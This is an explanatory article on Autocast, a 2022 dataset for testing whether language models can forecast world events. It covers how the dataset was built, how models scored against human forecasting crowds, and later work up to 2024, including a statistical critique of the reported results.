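# Autocast: a 2022 test of whether neural networks can forecast world events

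## What Autocast is and how it was built

Autocast is a dataset for testing whether language models (neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text) can forecast world events as well as a crowd of human forecasters. Zou, Xiao and colleagues built it for their 2022 paper, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*. It contains 6,707 questions from public forecasting tournaments, a daily record of the human participants' predictions, and an archive of dated news articles for the models to read. The researchers' best model got 65% of true/false questions right, while the crowd got 92%.

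### Judgmental forecasting and how to score it

Statistical forecasting uses a mathematical model to extend a series of past measurements. It works well when the series is long and the future resembles the past. When no such series exists, people use judgmental forecasting. For example, someone who wanted to know in 2021 when the border between the United States and Canada would reopen had very little history of pandemic closures to extrapolate from, and had to reason from news reports and background knowledge. The practical reason for trying to automate judgmental forecasting is that few people are skilled at it, so institutions use it for only a small number of questions.

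Much of what researchers know about human forecasting skill comes from tournaments. The organisers publish a question and the exact rule for settling it. Participants state probabilities, which they may revise until the question closes. Once the outcome is known, the organisers record the answer, which is called "resolving" the question, and score the participants. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the best-known tournament, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Six teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, and the Good Judgment Project won. Superforecasters are people whom organisers pick out for their exceptional records in such tournaments.

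Forecasting questions need precise wording. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question because it's unclear what would count as a collapse. It prefers to ask what score the country will receive in a named report on political freedom in 2050.

The human crowd forecast combines the forecasts of all participants on a platform. Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight. According to Metaculus, the result is often better than any individual predictor because people's biases tend to cancel out, unless the whole group leans the same way.

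Good forecasters should be calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is not enough, because someone who always forecasts the long-run average can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

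Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says f. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p. Percentage accuracy, the measure behind the 65% and the 92%, lacks this property. Kučinskas and colleagues point out that a forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not would be right every time while expressing almost no confidence.

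### Forecasting the past

Testing a forecasting model on future events can mean waiting years for the answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) uses Autocast to explain a faster method, which is to take a model whose training text stops in 2020, ask it about 2020 to 2023, and check the answers at once. Zou and colleagues call this retrodiction, and other researchers call it pastcasting or backtesting. People cannot do it properly because they already know what happened, so nobody today can fairly estimate how likely the collapse of the Soviet Union looked in 1980. In principle, a model avoids this problem if its training data contains nothing after a certain date, its knowledge cut-off.

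The danger is leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. It can come from the model's training text, in which case the model may recall what happened instead of predicting it. It can also come through retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones. Zou and colleagues therefore require that a model forecasting at time t be trained only on text written before t and read only news dated t or earlier. If it forecasts again the next day, it may read one more day of news.

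*ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) had already built a set of 10,392 questions on the same principle. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk site read news articles from 2019 and wrote questions that would have counted as forecasts before the article appeared. A model could read only articles from before a fixed date, out of a collection of about 510,000. Other workers checked the questions, and the team threw out 31% of them as either hopeless to guess or answerable with certainty from earlier news. To limit leakage, the team built its main systems on BERT, an older language model, because newer ones had learned from text published after the earliest question date.

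The best model from Jin and colleagues reached 60.1% accuracy on a mix of yes/no and four-option questions. For comparison, seven computer science graduate students answered 150 of the questions. Their majority vote was right 79.4% of the time when they could search Google for older articles, and 71.2% when they had only the ten articles the program had retrieved. The events had already happened, so the researchers told the students to ignore what they knew and to skip a question if they could not. They skipped 28.3% of questions on average. This baseline is hard to interpret, because half-remembered outcomes would raise it and skipping removes the events people had heard most about.

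Zou and colleagues objected to that baseline and to the questions, many of which they found ambiguous or nonsensical without context. One of their examples is "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?"

An informal test in May 2022 used questions closer to Autocast's. Mathias Kirk Bonde (2022), in *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions*, downloaded 788 resolved yes/no questions and had GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, give a probability for each. GPT-3's average squared error was 0.33, against 0.19 for the Metaculus community. Picking probabilities at random would also average about 0.33, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Kirk Bonde did not filter the questions by date, and many had resolved before OpenAI trained the model. Any leaked answers could only have helped GPT-3, so its poor score is more informative than a good one would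 have been. Kirk Bonde suspected, however, that GPT-3's trouble lay in turning beliefs into numbers.

### The questions, the crowd and the news

For Autocast, Zou and colleagues collected every available question from the platforms Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. PollyVote's page on crowd forecasting describes Good Judgment Open as a public extension of the team that won the IARPA tournament. CSET Foretell was a project of a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security policy. In January 2022 it joined a larger programme supporting US government decisions, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. Experienced forecasters had written the questions for real competitions, which addressed the main complaint about ForecastQA.

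The questions come in three formats: true/false, multiple choice, and questions whose answer is a number or a date. One multiple-choice question was "How many vacancies will arise on the U.S. Supreme Court in 2021?", with the options 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more (the answer was 0). Each question comes with background text and the criteria for resolving it. Politics accounts for 31% of the questions, social matters including COVID-19 for 22%, science and technology for 21%, and the economy for 20%. Some questions closed within days, and others concern events decades away.

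Each question comes with the crowd's forecast over time, from the day the question opened to the day it closed. For Good Judgment Open, Zou and colleagues explain in their supplement, this is the median of the most recent 40% of forecasts. For Metaculus, it is the platform's own recency-weighted median. The dataset does not include individual forecasts. Models can be trained on the crowd forecasts as well as compared against them. This gives a model more feedback than the single final answer to each question, because the forecasts show how informed people changed their minds as news arrived.

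The news archive comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the public web. It contains more than 200 gigabytes of articles from 2016 to mid-2022, sorted by publication date. A forum summary, *Paper: Forecasting world events with neural nets*, gives the example of a question open from 14 January to 23 March 2022. The model makes a forecast on each day and can use that day's news but nothing later.

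Only 471 of the resolved training questions are numerical, and their answers range over many orders of magnitude. To address this weakness, Zou and colleagues added IntervalQA, a companion dataset of tens of thousands of numerical problems from existing question sets. These problems don't involve forecasting, but they can be used to train models to give ranges that contain the true number as often as they should, and to test whether they do.

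### Splitting by date

Machine learning researchers normally divide a dataset at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Dividing forecasting questions at random would give away test answers. Zou and colleagues imagine a test question on whether Donald Trump will win the 2020 election and a training question on whether President Biden will pass the stimulus. The words "President Biden" in the training question reveal the election result.

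Autocast divides its questions at 11 May 2021. Questions that closed or resolved before that day are in the training set, and those that closed or resolved later are in the test set, which runs to mid-2022. Developers can also train on unresolved questions by using the crowd forecast in place of the answer, but the paper's supplement forbids using crowd forecasts from after 11 May 2021 because they reflect events in the test period. The paper's own models used no unresolved questions.

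A drawback of splitting the questions by date is that the test set covers only one year. Social questions made up 12.6% of the training set and 28.2% of the test set, possibly because of the pandemic. Human forecasters also face changes in subject matter, so this shift is arguably a fair part of the task. A more lasting limitation, which Zou and colleagues noted, is that the split protects the test only if a model learned from nothing after the cut-off. T5, the 2020 Google model on which their main systems relied, met that condition, but no current leading model does, so for current models the Autocast test set is partly a test of memory.

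### Negated questions

If most true/false questions in a set resolve "no", a model can score well by always answering "no". To prevent this, Zou and colleagues paired each true/false question with a negated version that has the opposite answer. A version of GPT-3 designed for editing text wrote the negations, and the researchers checked them by hand. Guessing blindly or always giving the same answer should then score about 50%.

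The negations enlarge the dataset considerably:

| | Original questions | With negations |
|---|---|---|
| Training, resolved | 2,815 | 4,411 |
| Training, unresolved | 1,375 | 1,974 |
| Test, resolved | 907 | 1,292 |
| Test, unresolved | 1,610 | 2,305 |
| Total | 6,707 | 9,982 |

The supplement's text gives the enlarged total as 9,757, but the rows of the table add up to 9,982, which is probably the correct figure.

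Only the 1,292 resolved test questions count towards the published scores, and 775 of them are true/false. The true/false questions come in pairs, so these 775 cover only about 390 separate events. A model with consistent views gets both questions in a pair right or both wrong, so the effective sample is smaller than 775. The supplement lists 3,187 true/false questions in the resolved training set and 775 in the test set. Both numbers are odd, which would be impossible if every pair stayed in the same set. Either the counts contain an error or the date that divides the sets separates a few pairs, too few to change the results much.

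### Why the authors called it safety work

The argument that forecasting events such as elections and missile tests could make AI safer goes back to Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. They observed that nuclear weapons are reliable, yet misunderstanding and political turbulence brought the world close to nuclear disaster during the Cold War. Reliable AI could be dangerous in the same way if the institutions using it make bad decisions. They proposed forecasting tools as one remedy and suggested testing them on pivotal historical events, using only data from before each event. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the paper's authors, also worked on Autocast.

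*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) made the same case, using the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of leaders having to decide quickly, with little foresight and inflamed passions. The paper also provides a questionnaire for researchers to describe how a project affects existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Autocast researchers included a completed copy in their supplement, where their central claim is that better forecasts could settle factual questions for legislatures, regulators and company managers, and so help them handle the turbulence that advanced AI may cause. They argued that fewer blunders would lower the risk of war, which would reduce the pressure to turn AI into a weapon. They also hoped that good forecasting tools would counteract highly persuasive or manipulative AI.

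This is a long causal chain, and the paper tests only its first link, whether models can forecast at all. Zou and colleagues acknowledged the weaknesses. The most awkward is that a model that predicts better may simply be more capable in general, in which case the research speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe. They noted that IQ predicts forecasting skill in people only moderately, and hardly at all at the extremes, which suggests that forecasting is a specific skill. AI Impacts likewise ranks intelligence behind past performance, frequent updating, deliberation time and teamwork as a predictor of forecasting accuracy. But evidence about people may not apply to neural networks, and Autocast's own results point the other way, since larger models generally performed better when they could read the news. Zou and colleagues proposed to work on better forecasting systems around a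 model instead of better general models. They wrote that safety researchers should stop working on the problem if the side effects still proved hard to avoid.

Another reservation is that tournaments don't test forecasts of rare disasters well. They are good at refining probabilities between roughly 5% and 95%, but nobody has designed one that can check a forecast of one in a million. Under the Brier score formula above, if an event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0% does worse than one who says 1% by an average of only (0 − 0.01)² = 0.0001. The penalty is the same even if the event would kill millions, so a forecaster can ignore every catastrophe and still rank high on a leaderboard.

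A forecasting system cannot help with a question that nobody thinks to ask, which the Autocast paper describes as the larger problem. According to the paper, bringing a neglected danger to people's attention is worth orders of magnitude more than shifting a known probability by a few points, and brainstorming tools are a better investment for that purpose.

They also worried about how leaders would use the forecasts. Some might put off a decision until they have a reliable forecast, by which time prevention has become expensive or impossible. Others might treat a 3% chance as zero and take risks they would otherwise avoid.

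## How the 2022 models scored against the human crowd

Zou and colleagues tested four kinds of model on Autocast, two with news and two without, each in three sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even the largest model, with 4.3 billion parameters, was small for 2022. The version of GPT-3 that wrote the negated questions had 175 billion.

### The four kinds of model

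UnifiedQA-v2 is a question-answering model trained on a wide range of existing tasks. Zou and colleagues gave it the Autocast questions with no extra training and no news, which tests whether general question-answering ability carries over to forecasting. The model had never learned to give numerical answers, so for those questions they reported the score for random guessing.

The researchers fine-tuned T5 by continuing its training on Autocast's resolved training questions and their answers. T5 could learn which kinds of question tend to resolve "yes", but it was given no news and its original training text dated from before 2020, so it had no information about the events of 2021 and 2022.

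FiD Static adds news to T5, in four steps:

1. For each day that a question is open, a search formula called BM25 finds matching articles. BM25 scores an article by the words it shares with the question, and rare words count for more.
2. A separate neural network reads the question and each article together and reranks the articles by relevance.
3. The system pools the articles from all the days, keeps the ten best, and cuts each one off after 512 tokens (words or parts of words).
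4. T5 processes each article separately alongside the question, then draws on all ten results at once to produce an answer. The name of this method is Fusion-in-Decoder, hence "FiD".

The search found the headline "Marcos Jr holds big lead in poll for Philippines presidency" for a question on who would win the 2022 Philippine presidential election, which Marcos won.

FiD Temporal reads each day's top article, which a trained FiD Static model turns into a list of numbers that represents its content. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, takes in these lists in date order and makes a new forecast after each one. Autocast questions stay open for 130 days on average (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, *AutoCast++*, 2023), so FiD Temporal usually takes in far more than ten articles.

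FiD Temporal also learns from the crowd, because Zou and colleagues trained it to predict, for each day, the average of that day's crowd forecast and the final outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the crowd gave an event a 0.7 chance, the target would be (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85 if it happened and (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35 if it didn't.

If the crowd is calibrated, these targets are right on average. Events that the crowd puts at 0.7 happen 70% of the time. The target is 0.85 when they happen and 0.35 when they don't, so the average target is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.7. But each target is less extreme than an outcome of 0 or 1, which matters for the calibration results below.

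### The combined Score

The measure for true/false and multiple-choice questions is the percentage of correct answers. For numerical questions it is the distance between the forecast and the answer, as a percentage of the range of possible answers, so lower is better. The combined Score puts the three together:

Score = (true/false accuracy + multiple-choice accuracy − numerical error) / 2

A perfect forecaster would score 100, and the worst possible score is −50. The best model, the largest FiD Static, scored (65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9)/2 = 40.6. The crowd scored (92.4 + 81.0 − 8.5)/2 = 82.5.

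| Model | Parameters (billions) | True/false (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Numerical error (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 | 18.8 |
| Human crowd | – | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 | 82.5 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.2 | 45.4 | 23.5 | 34.5 | 17.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 0.8 | 48.2 | 23.5 | 34.5 | 18.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 2.8 | 54.9 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 22.8 |
| T5 | 0.2 | 61.3 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 32.4 |
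| T5 | 0.8 | 60.0 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 33.7 |
| T5 | 2.8 | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 32.5 |
| FiD Static | 0.2 | 62.0 | 29.6 | 24.5 | 33.5 |
| FiD Static | 0.8 | 64.1 | 32.4 | 21.8 | 37.4 |
| FiD Static | 2.8 | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 | 40.6 |
| FiD Temporal | 0.6 | 62.0 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 35.8 |
| FiD Temporal | 1.5 | 63.8 | 32.4 | 21.0 | 37.6 |
| FiD Temporal | 4.3 | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 | 40.1 |

Random guessing scores 18.8, the best model scored 40.6 and the crowd scored 82.5, so the best model closed about a third of the gap between guessing and the crowd. It closed 36% of the gap on true/false questions, 23% on multiple choice and 56% on numerical questions.

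The numerical figure overstates the models' skill because random guessing is a bad strategy for numbers. If the answers are spread evenly over the range, a random guess misses by a third of the range on average, while always guessing the middle misses by only a quarter. Someone with no knowledge could therefore score about 23.6 overall, and from that baseline the best model closed a little under 30% of the gap.

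The numerical errors are also larger than they look. One Autocast question has possible answers from 1 to 500,000 on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, an error of 19.9% is a factor of about 14, and the crowd's 8.5% is a factor of about 3.

The models did worst on science and technology questions, while the crowd did about equally well in every category. Zou and colleagues argued that the weakness was specific to forecasting, since T5 comes close to human performance on SQuAD, a standard reading comprehension test. Astral Codex Ten called the result unsurprising for such weak, obsolete AI but valued the paper as a first attempt to measure forecasting ability. A reply under the forum summary *Paper* reported that the median Metaculus forecast was that AI would come near human level on these questions in 2026.

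### Whether news and model size helped

The paper claims that models do better when they can read relevant news and when they are larger. Zou and colleagues reported no error bars, so checking these claims against the table requires a rough estimate of how much the scores would vary by chance. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n).

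The 775 true/false test questions cover only about 390 separate events, so the best model's score of 65.4% has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Treating all 775 questions as independent would understate the error at 1.7 points. The model's score of 35.8% on the 176 multiple-choice questions has a standard error of 3.6 points. The difference between two models has a larger standard error, about 3.5 points on true/false and 5 on multiple choice, because both scores are uncertain. Chance can easily produce differences of up to about 7 points on true/false and 10 on multiple choice.

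These figures are probably somewhat too large for comparisons between models, because the models all answered the same questions and hard questions tend to be hard for all of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, therefore recommends comparing models question by question, but that requires each model's individual answers. On the other hand, the figures leave out the variation from retraining the same model.

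Zou and colleagues report that retrieving news articles raised the average Score by 93% over UnifiedQA and by 15% over T5. The 93% gain is weak evidence that news helps, because UnifiedQA also had no training on Autocast. Comparing T5 with FiD Static is fairer, since FiD Static is T5 with articles added. Among the smallest models, news raised true/false accuracy from 61.3% to 62.0%, which could easily be chance, and worsened the numerical error from 20.5 to 24.5. Among the largest models, news raised true/false accuracy from 60.0% to 65.4% and multiple-choice accuracy from 26.8% to 35.8%. Each of these gains is less than two standard errors, but the combined Score rose by 8.1 points, with a standard error of about 3 (leaving out the numerical questions, whose standard error can't be computed from the table). News therefore probably did help the largest model.

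The claim about size holds only for the models that read news. FiD Static's Score rises from 33.5 to 37.4 to 40.6 as it grows. FiD Temporal follows a similar path, but this isn't independent confirmation because every FiD Temporal model contains a FiD Static model. T5 without news stays flat at 32.4, 33.7 and 32.5. It's hard to see much skill in UnifiedQA's apparent improvement with size, because its smallest version is about as far below 50% on true/false questions as its largest is above. The pattern fits Zou and colleagues' suggestion that larger models learn to get more out of the articles.

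More surprisingly, T5 scored 60% on true/false questions without any news, about two-thirds of the way from a coin flip to the best model's 65.4%. One possible explanation is that the negated questions didn't fully remove the advantage of knowing that most events fail to happen. Suppose 60% of the original questions resolved "no". Once the negations are added, a model that always answers "no" gets 50%, but one that answers "no" to ordinary questions and "yes" to negated ones gets 60% without knowing anything about world events. T5 could learn this rule from fine-tuning, and a larger model would be no better at it. If that is what happened, a fairer baseline for true/false questions is nearer 60% than 50%, and the models had less forecasting skill than it appears from the headline figure.

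### Calibration

Zou and colleagues concluded that training on crowd forecasts neither helped nor harmed the models' accuracy. Averaged over the three model sizes, FiD Temporal, which was trained on those forecasts, scored 37.8 and FiD Static scored 37.2, but FiD Static had the highest single score.

On the true/false and multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 40% for the largest FiD Static model, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd. To measure it, Zou and colleagues sorted the forecasts by probability, divided them into groups of 50, and compared each group's stated probabilities with how often its forecasts were right.

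An error of 40% is about what the largest FiD Static model would have gotten if it had been 100% confident in every answer, since it was right on about 60% of all questions in the two formats combined. Its overconfidence probably came from training on outcomes alone, which rewarded it for being as sure as possible about questions whose answers it had already seen. FiD Temporal trained on targets that were mostly less extreme, such as the 0.85 and 0.35 in the example above.

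Training on crowd forecasts may not explain all of the improvement. FiD Temporal also has a different design, more parameters and more articles as input, and the paper includes no version trained only on outcomes. Some of the crowd's 8% is probably noise. With only 50 forecasts in a group, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% will typically see a gap of about 4 points between that figure and the share of forecasts that prove correct.

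Better calibration is useful even without better accuracy, because a decision-maker can work with a model that is often wrong if it gives low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. However it ranks on accuracy, a model that is always certain and wrong 40% of the time is close to useless.

### What the gap to the crowd means

The 27-point gap on true/false questions is far too large to be due to chance, though it is less clear what the gap measures. By the same formula, the crowd's 92.4% has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the gap is about ten times its own standard error.

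One problem is that the comparison uses accuracy instead of the Brier score. Accuracy is "proper" in the terms of Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), because no forecast does better on average than an honest one. But Brehmer and Gneiting's *Properization* (2018) shows that it is not "strictly proper", because dishonest forecasts can do equally well. If an event has a 70% chance, forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% will each be counted right 70% of the time. The honest forecast of 70% has the lowest, and so best, expected Brier score, at 0.21, compared with 0.246 for 51% and 0.294 for 99%. Accuracy therefore doesn't reflect the difference in calibration between FiD Static and FiD Temporal, or part of the crowd's advantage over both.

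A bigger problem is that the crowd's score uses its last forecast before the question closed, when forecasting is usually easiest. For questions open at least two months, Zou and colleagues plotted scores over the final 60 days for the crowd and for a combination of two FiD Temporal models, and both rose steadily. The crowd's 92.4% therefore measures how well people forecast when most of the evidence is in, not how well they forecast months ahead.

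Some questions hardly need forecasting near their closing date. One asked how many hurricanes of Category 4 or above would occur in the Atlantic between 5 July and 30 November 2019. Yan and colleagues found an article from 29 November that reviewed the season and named two Category 5 storms, and two was the correct answer. The BM25 search had tended to return articles from around the time the question opened.

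A participant in a later Autocast competition objected that many questions were close to "historical fact lookup" in their last day or two. The organisers, replying as Autocast (2022) in *Forecasting*, called this an important point but said most questions still had some uncertainty, such as when Queen Elizabeth II would cease to be queen, which resolved unexpectedly. The participant also noted that a question that closes long before its stated deadline has probably resolved "yes", because the event has already happened. The organisers agreed that this gave some signal, though probably not enough for a high score. They accepted that testing forecasts on random dates would be much harder, but kept to the final forecast for that round as "the simpler case".

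*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much timing matters. It scored crowds at up to five times during each question's life and found them right 77.0% of the time. However, its questions were different, and many came from prediction markets that Autocast did not use. On Metaculus questions alone, the crowd reached 86.6%, much closer to Autocast's 92.4%. Using the last forecast therefore probably raised Autocast's crowd figure by several points, but the whole 15-point difference can't be attributed to timing.

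The contest was still fair to the models, because they could retrieve news right up to the day a question closed or resolved, just as people could read it. But the late date changes the likely reason the models failed. If the answer was often in the news, they lost partly because their search missed the right article or because they failed to understand it, and only partly because they were bad at judging an uncertain future. Zou and colleagues similarly wrote that using the retrieved articles more effectively could bring large improvements.

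### IntervalQA

Autocast scores numerical forecasts on a single best guess. IntervalQA, the companion dataset, tests whether a model can also estimate how uncertain its guess is. It contains "about 30,000" numerical questions according to the paper, though the three parts listed in the supplement total 41,813. The questions come from trivia, school arithmetic, reading comprehension and similar datasets.

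Zou and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a family of small language models from Microsoft, to give a best guess and ten confidence intervals around it, from 50% to 95%. Good 80% intervals should contain the right answer 80% of the time. The model builds the intervals outwards from its guess, so each contains the narrower ones. During training, the program checks each confidence level on a batch of 100 questions. If too few answers fall inside the intervals at that level, it penalises the model for the misses, which widens the intervals. Otherwise it penalises their width, which narrows them.

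To score the results, the researchers sorted the questions by the size of the correct answer and divided them into equal groups. In each group, they compared the share of answers that fell inside the intervals with the intervals' stated confidence level. They used groups because an overall average can hide errors. If a model's 80% intervals contained every small number but only 60% of the large ones, they could still average 80% overall.

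| Parameters (millions) | Error of best guess | Median interval width | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20.8 | 2,072.4 | 19.1 |
| 44 | 20.3 | 1,115.7 | 16.6 |
| 86 | 19.6 | 763.1 | 16.9 |
| 304 | 18.1 | 305.4 | 13.5 |

Calibration error fell from 19.1% to 13.5% as the models grew, though not at every step. The clearest gain was in the intervals, which narrowed by 85%, while the best guesses improved only slightly.

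The calibration measure is flawed because it groups questions by their true answers, which the model can't know in advance. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and gives an 80% interval of 10 to 90 every time. Exactly 80% of the answers fall inside, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But if the questions are sorted into ten groups by their answers, the interval contains none of the answers in the lowest and highest groups and all of the answers in the other eight, so the calibration error is 40%. The measure therefore penalises ignorance as well as misplaced confidence, and some of the larger models' improvement may come from knowing more of the answers.

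## Later tests on past questions, 2022 to 2026

### The prize competition

Soon after the dataset came out, its creators announced a competition with $625,000 in prizes for better forecasting systems. The Autocast competition page dates the warm-up round from 14 September 2022 to 17 April 2023. In *Source of funding*, a participant, hrosspet (2022), asked who was paying. The organisers replied in January 2023 that they were waiting for a decision from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. They said that if it declined, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that Dan Hendrycks runs, would pay for a $125,000 round. Astral Codex Ten reported that by April the organisers planned only a reduced version because they lacked funds.

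The competition page lists no results, and no final ranking or list of winners seems to be public. Halawi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no system in the competition had come near the human forecasters. But for this they cite only the original Autocast paper, which came out three months before the competition opened, so it's unclear what they based the claim on.

### Autocast++

Yan and colleagues raised the best scores to 67.9% on true/false questions and 44.1% on multiple choice. Their system, Autocast++, has the same basic design as FiD Static but uses GPT-3 to rate and summarise news articles. It starts with the 50 articles that the BM25 word search ranks highest. GPT-3 rates each article's relevance from 0 to 4 several times, and the system multiplies the average rating by a recency score. This score favours articles published near the end of the period a question is open, when the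 crowd's accuracy usually rises fastest. GPT-3 then summarises the ten highest-scoring articles for T5 to read.

Most of the gain came from using GPT-3 to summarize articles and rerank them by relevance. In the smallest model, summaries alone raised multiple-choice accuracy from 29.6% to 42.3%, and reranking alone raised it to 39.8%. FiD Static cuts each article off after 512 tokens, so the summaries probably helped by including facts from later in the article. Yan and colleagues also trained the model on the crowd's changing forecasts, but this made almost no difference to the full system, as Zou and colleagues had found with FiD Temporal.

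The paper's abstract reports a 48% improvement on multiple choice, which is the relative gain for the smallest models (from 29.6% to 43.8%). That gain is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. For the largest models, the gains were only 8.3 points on multiple choice and 2.5 on true/false, and either could be chance. The largest model's combined Score works out to 46.1, up from 40.6 but far below the crowd's 82.5.

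Model size also mattered much less than before. The smallest Autocast++ model beat the largest FiD Static model on both kinds of question, with less than a tenth of the parameters. However, the far larger GPT-3 had already picked out the useful facts for it. The result supports Zou and colleagues' suggestion that larger models get more out of the articles.

Better search can also find articles that nearly give the answer. For the question about the 2019 hurricane season, it found an article published the day before the question closed. GPT-3's summary of the article mentions three major hurricanes, two of them Category 5, and includes the National Hurricane Center's forecast of no more storms. The model only had to guess that the third hurricane was a Category 3 to answer correctly. This question closed in 2019, so it is in the training set and did not itself raise the test score. But the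 system searches the same way for test questions, so some of its improvement may come from finding answers already in the news.

### Why the dataset aged

Yan and colleagues left newer language models out of their comparison because those models might have learned the answers in training. The competition had a similar rule. Damien Laird, who writes about forecasting global catastrophes, pointed out in 2023 that the rule solved this problem but excluded the most powerful models.

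Asking a newer model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus and others, cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score when researchers told models to pretend they didn't know the outcomes. Zou and colleagues had planned to add new questions to Autocast periodically, which would have postponed the problem. But by 2024, the leading models' knowledge cut-offs were later than the end of the test set, and Halawi and colleagues collected new questions instead.

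In July 2025, the median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will an ML model achieve 90% of human-crowd performance on Autocast?* (2022) was 4 September 2026. By September 2025 it had moved to 3 February 2027, and the question was still open. Only 31 people had made forecasts. In July 2025 they put a 25% chance on dates before 29 November 2024, which had already passed, so some of the forecasts were probably out of date.

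If the target is 90% of the crowd's combined Score, a model needs about 74. A recent model might well reach that, but that would be weak evidence that it can forecast, because it could remember the events of 2021 and 2022. A convincing result would need a much better model than T5 whose training text stopped before the test period, and developers have little commercial reason to build one.

### A new test in 2024

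Halawi and colleagues collected true/false questions from Autocast's three sources and from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the crowd's forecast. All 914 test questions opened on or after 1 June 2023, after the models' stated cut-offs. The researchers used only questions that had resolved before that date for training and tuning, and discarded questions that opened before it but resolved later.

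They first tested 14 language models without news. Most scored about 0.25 or worse, no better than always answering 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. The researchers then built a system around GPT-4 with three stages:

1. **Search.** A language model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For an election, these might cover polls, campaign finance and the economy. The system searches two news services for articles published between the question's opening and the forecast date. GPT-3.5 removes irrelevant articles and summarises the rest, and the system keeps the 15 most relevant summaries.
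2. **Reasoning.** GPT-4 restates the question, lists reasons why the event might or might not happen, and weighs them to reach a first estimate. It then checks the estimate for over- or underconfidence and considers how often similar events happen.
3. **Averaging.** GPT-4 makes three forecasts from different prompts, and a fine-tuned version of GPT-4 makes three more. The system takes a trimmed mean of the six, which limits the effect of outliers.

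To fine-tune GPT-4, the researchers generated 73,632 written forecasts on the training questions and kept only those that scored better than the crowd. They also dropped any that differed from the crowd's probability by more than 0.15, because learning from bold forecasts that happened to be right could make the model overconfident. That left 13,253 forecasts, and they used the 6,000 most recent.

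| | Brier score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without news | 0.206 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 with news | 0.186 | 70.6 |
| Full system, including fine-tuned GPT-4 | 0.179 | 71.5 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 | 77.0 |
| Weighted average of system and crowd | 0.146 | 77.8 |

The full system closed about 70% of the gap between the score for always answering 50% and the crowd's score. News contributed much more than fine-tuning. The system was weakest on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge.

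According to the paper's abstract, the system "nears the crowd aggregate" and surpasses it in some settings. The clearest such setting was early in a question's life, when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70% and the search had found at least five relevant articles. The system scored 0.240 on these forecasts and the crowd scored 0.247. They made up only 22% of the forecasts, and neither score is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

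FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, a September 2024 critique, objected to Halawi and colleagues' use of the word "nears". They had called a lead of 0.02 over the 50% baseline a large margin, so by their own standard the crowd's lead of 0.03 over their system was large too. The objection is fair, though FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declared a conflict of interest. FutureSearch also judged Halawi and colleagues' paper the best of the four it examined.

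The gap between AI and crowd accuracy was 27 points in 2022 and 5.5 in 2024. Most of the difference came from the crowd's lower accuracy on the 2024 test, which used different questions and earlier forecasts. AI accuracy rose by only about 6 points, from 65.4% to 71.5%.

About two-thirds of the new questions came from the two prediction markets. Halawi and colleagues chose up to five forecast dates per question, spaced so that most fell soon after the question opened. The k-th forecast comes (D − 1)^(k/5) days after opening, where D is the number of days the question is due to stay open. For a 70-day question, which is roughly the average length, the forecasts fall on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69.

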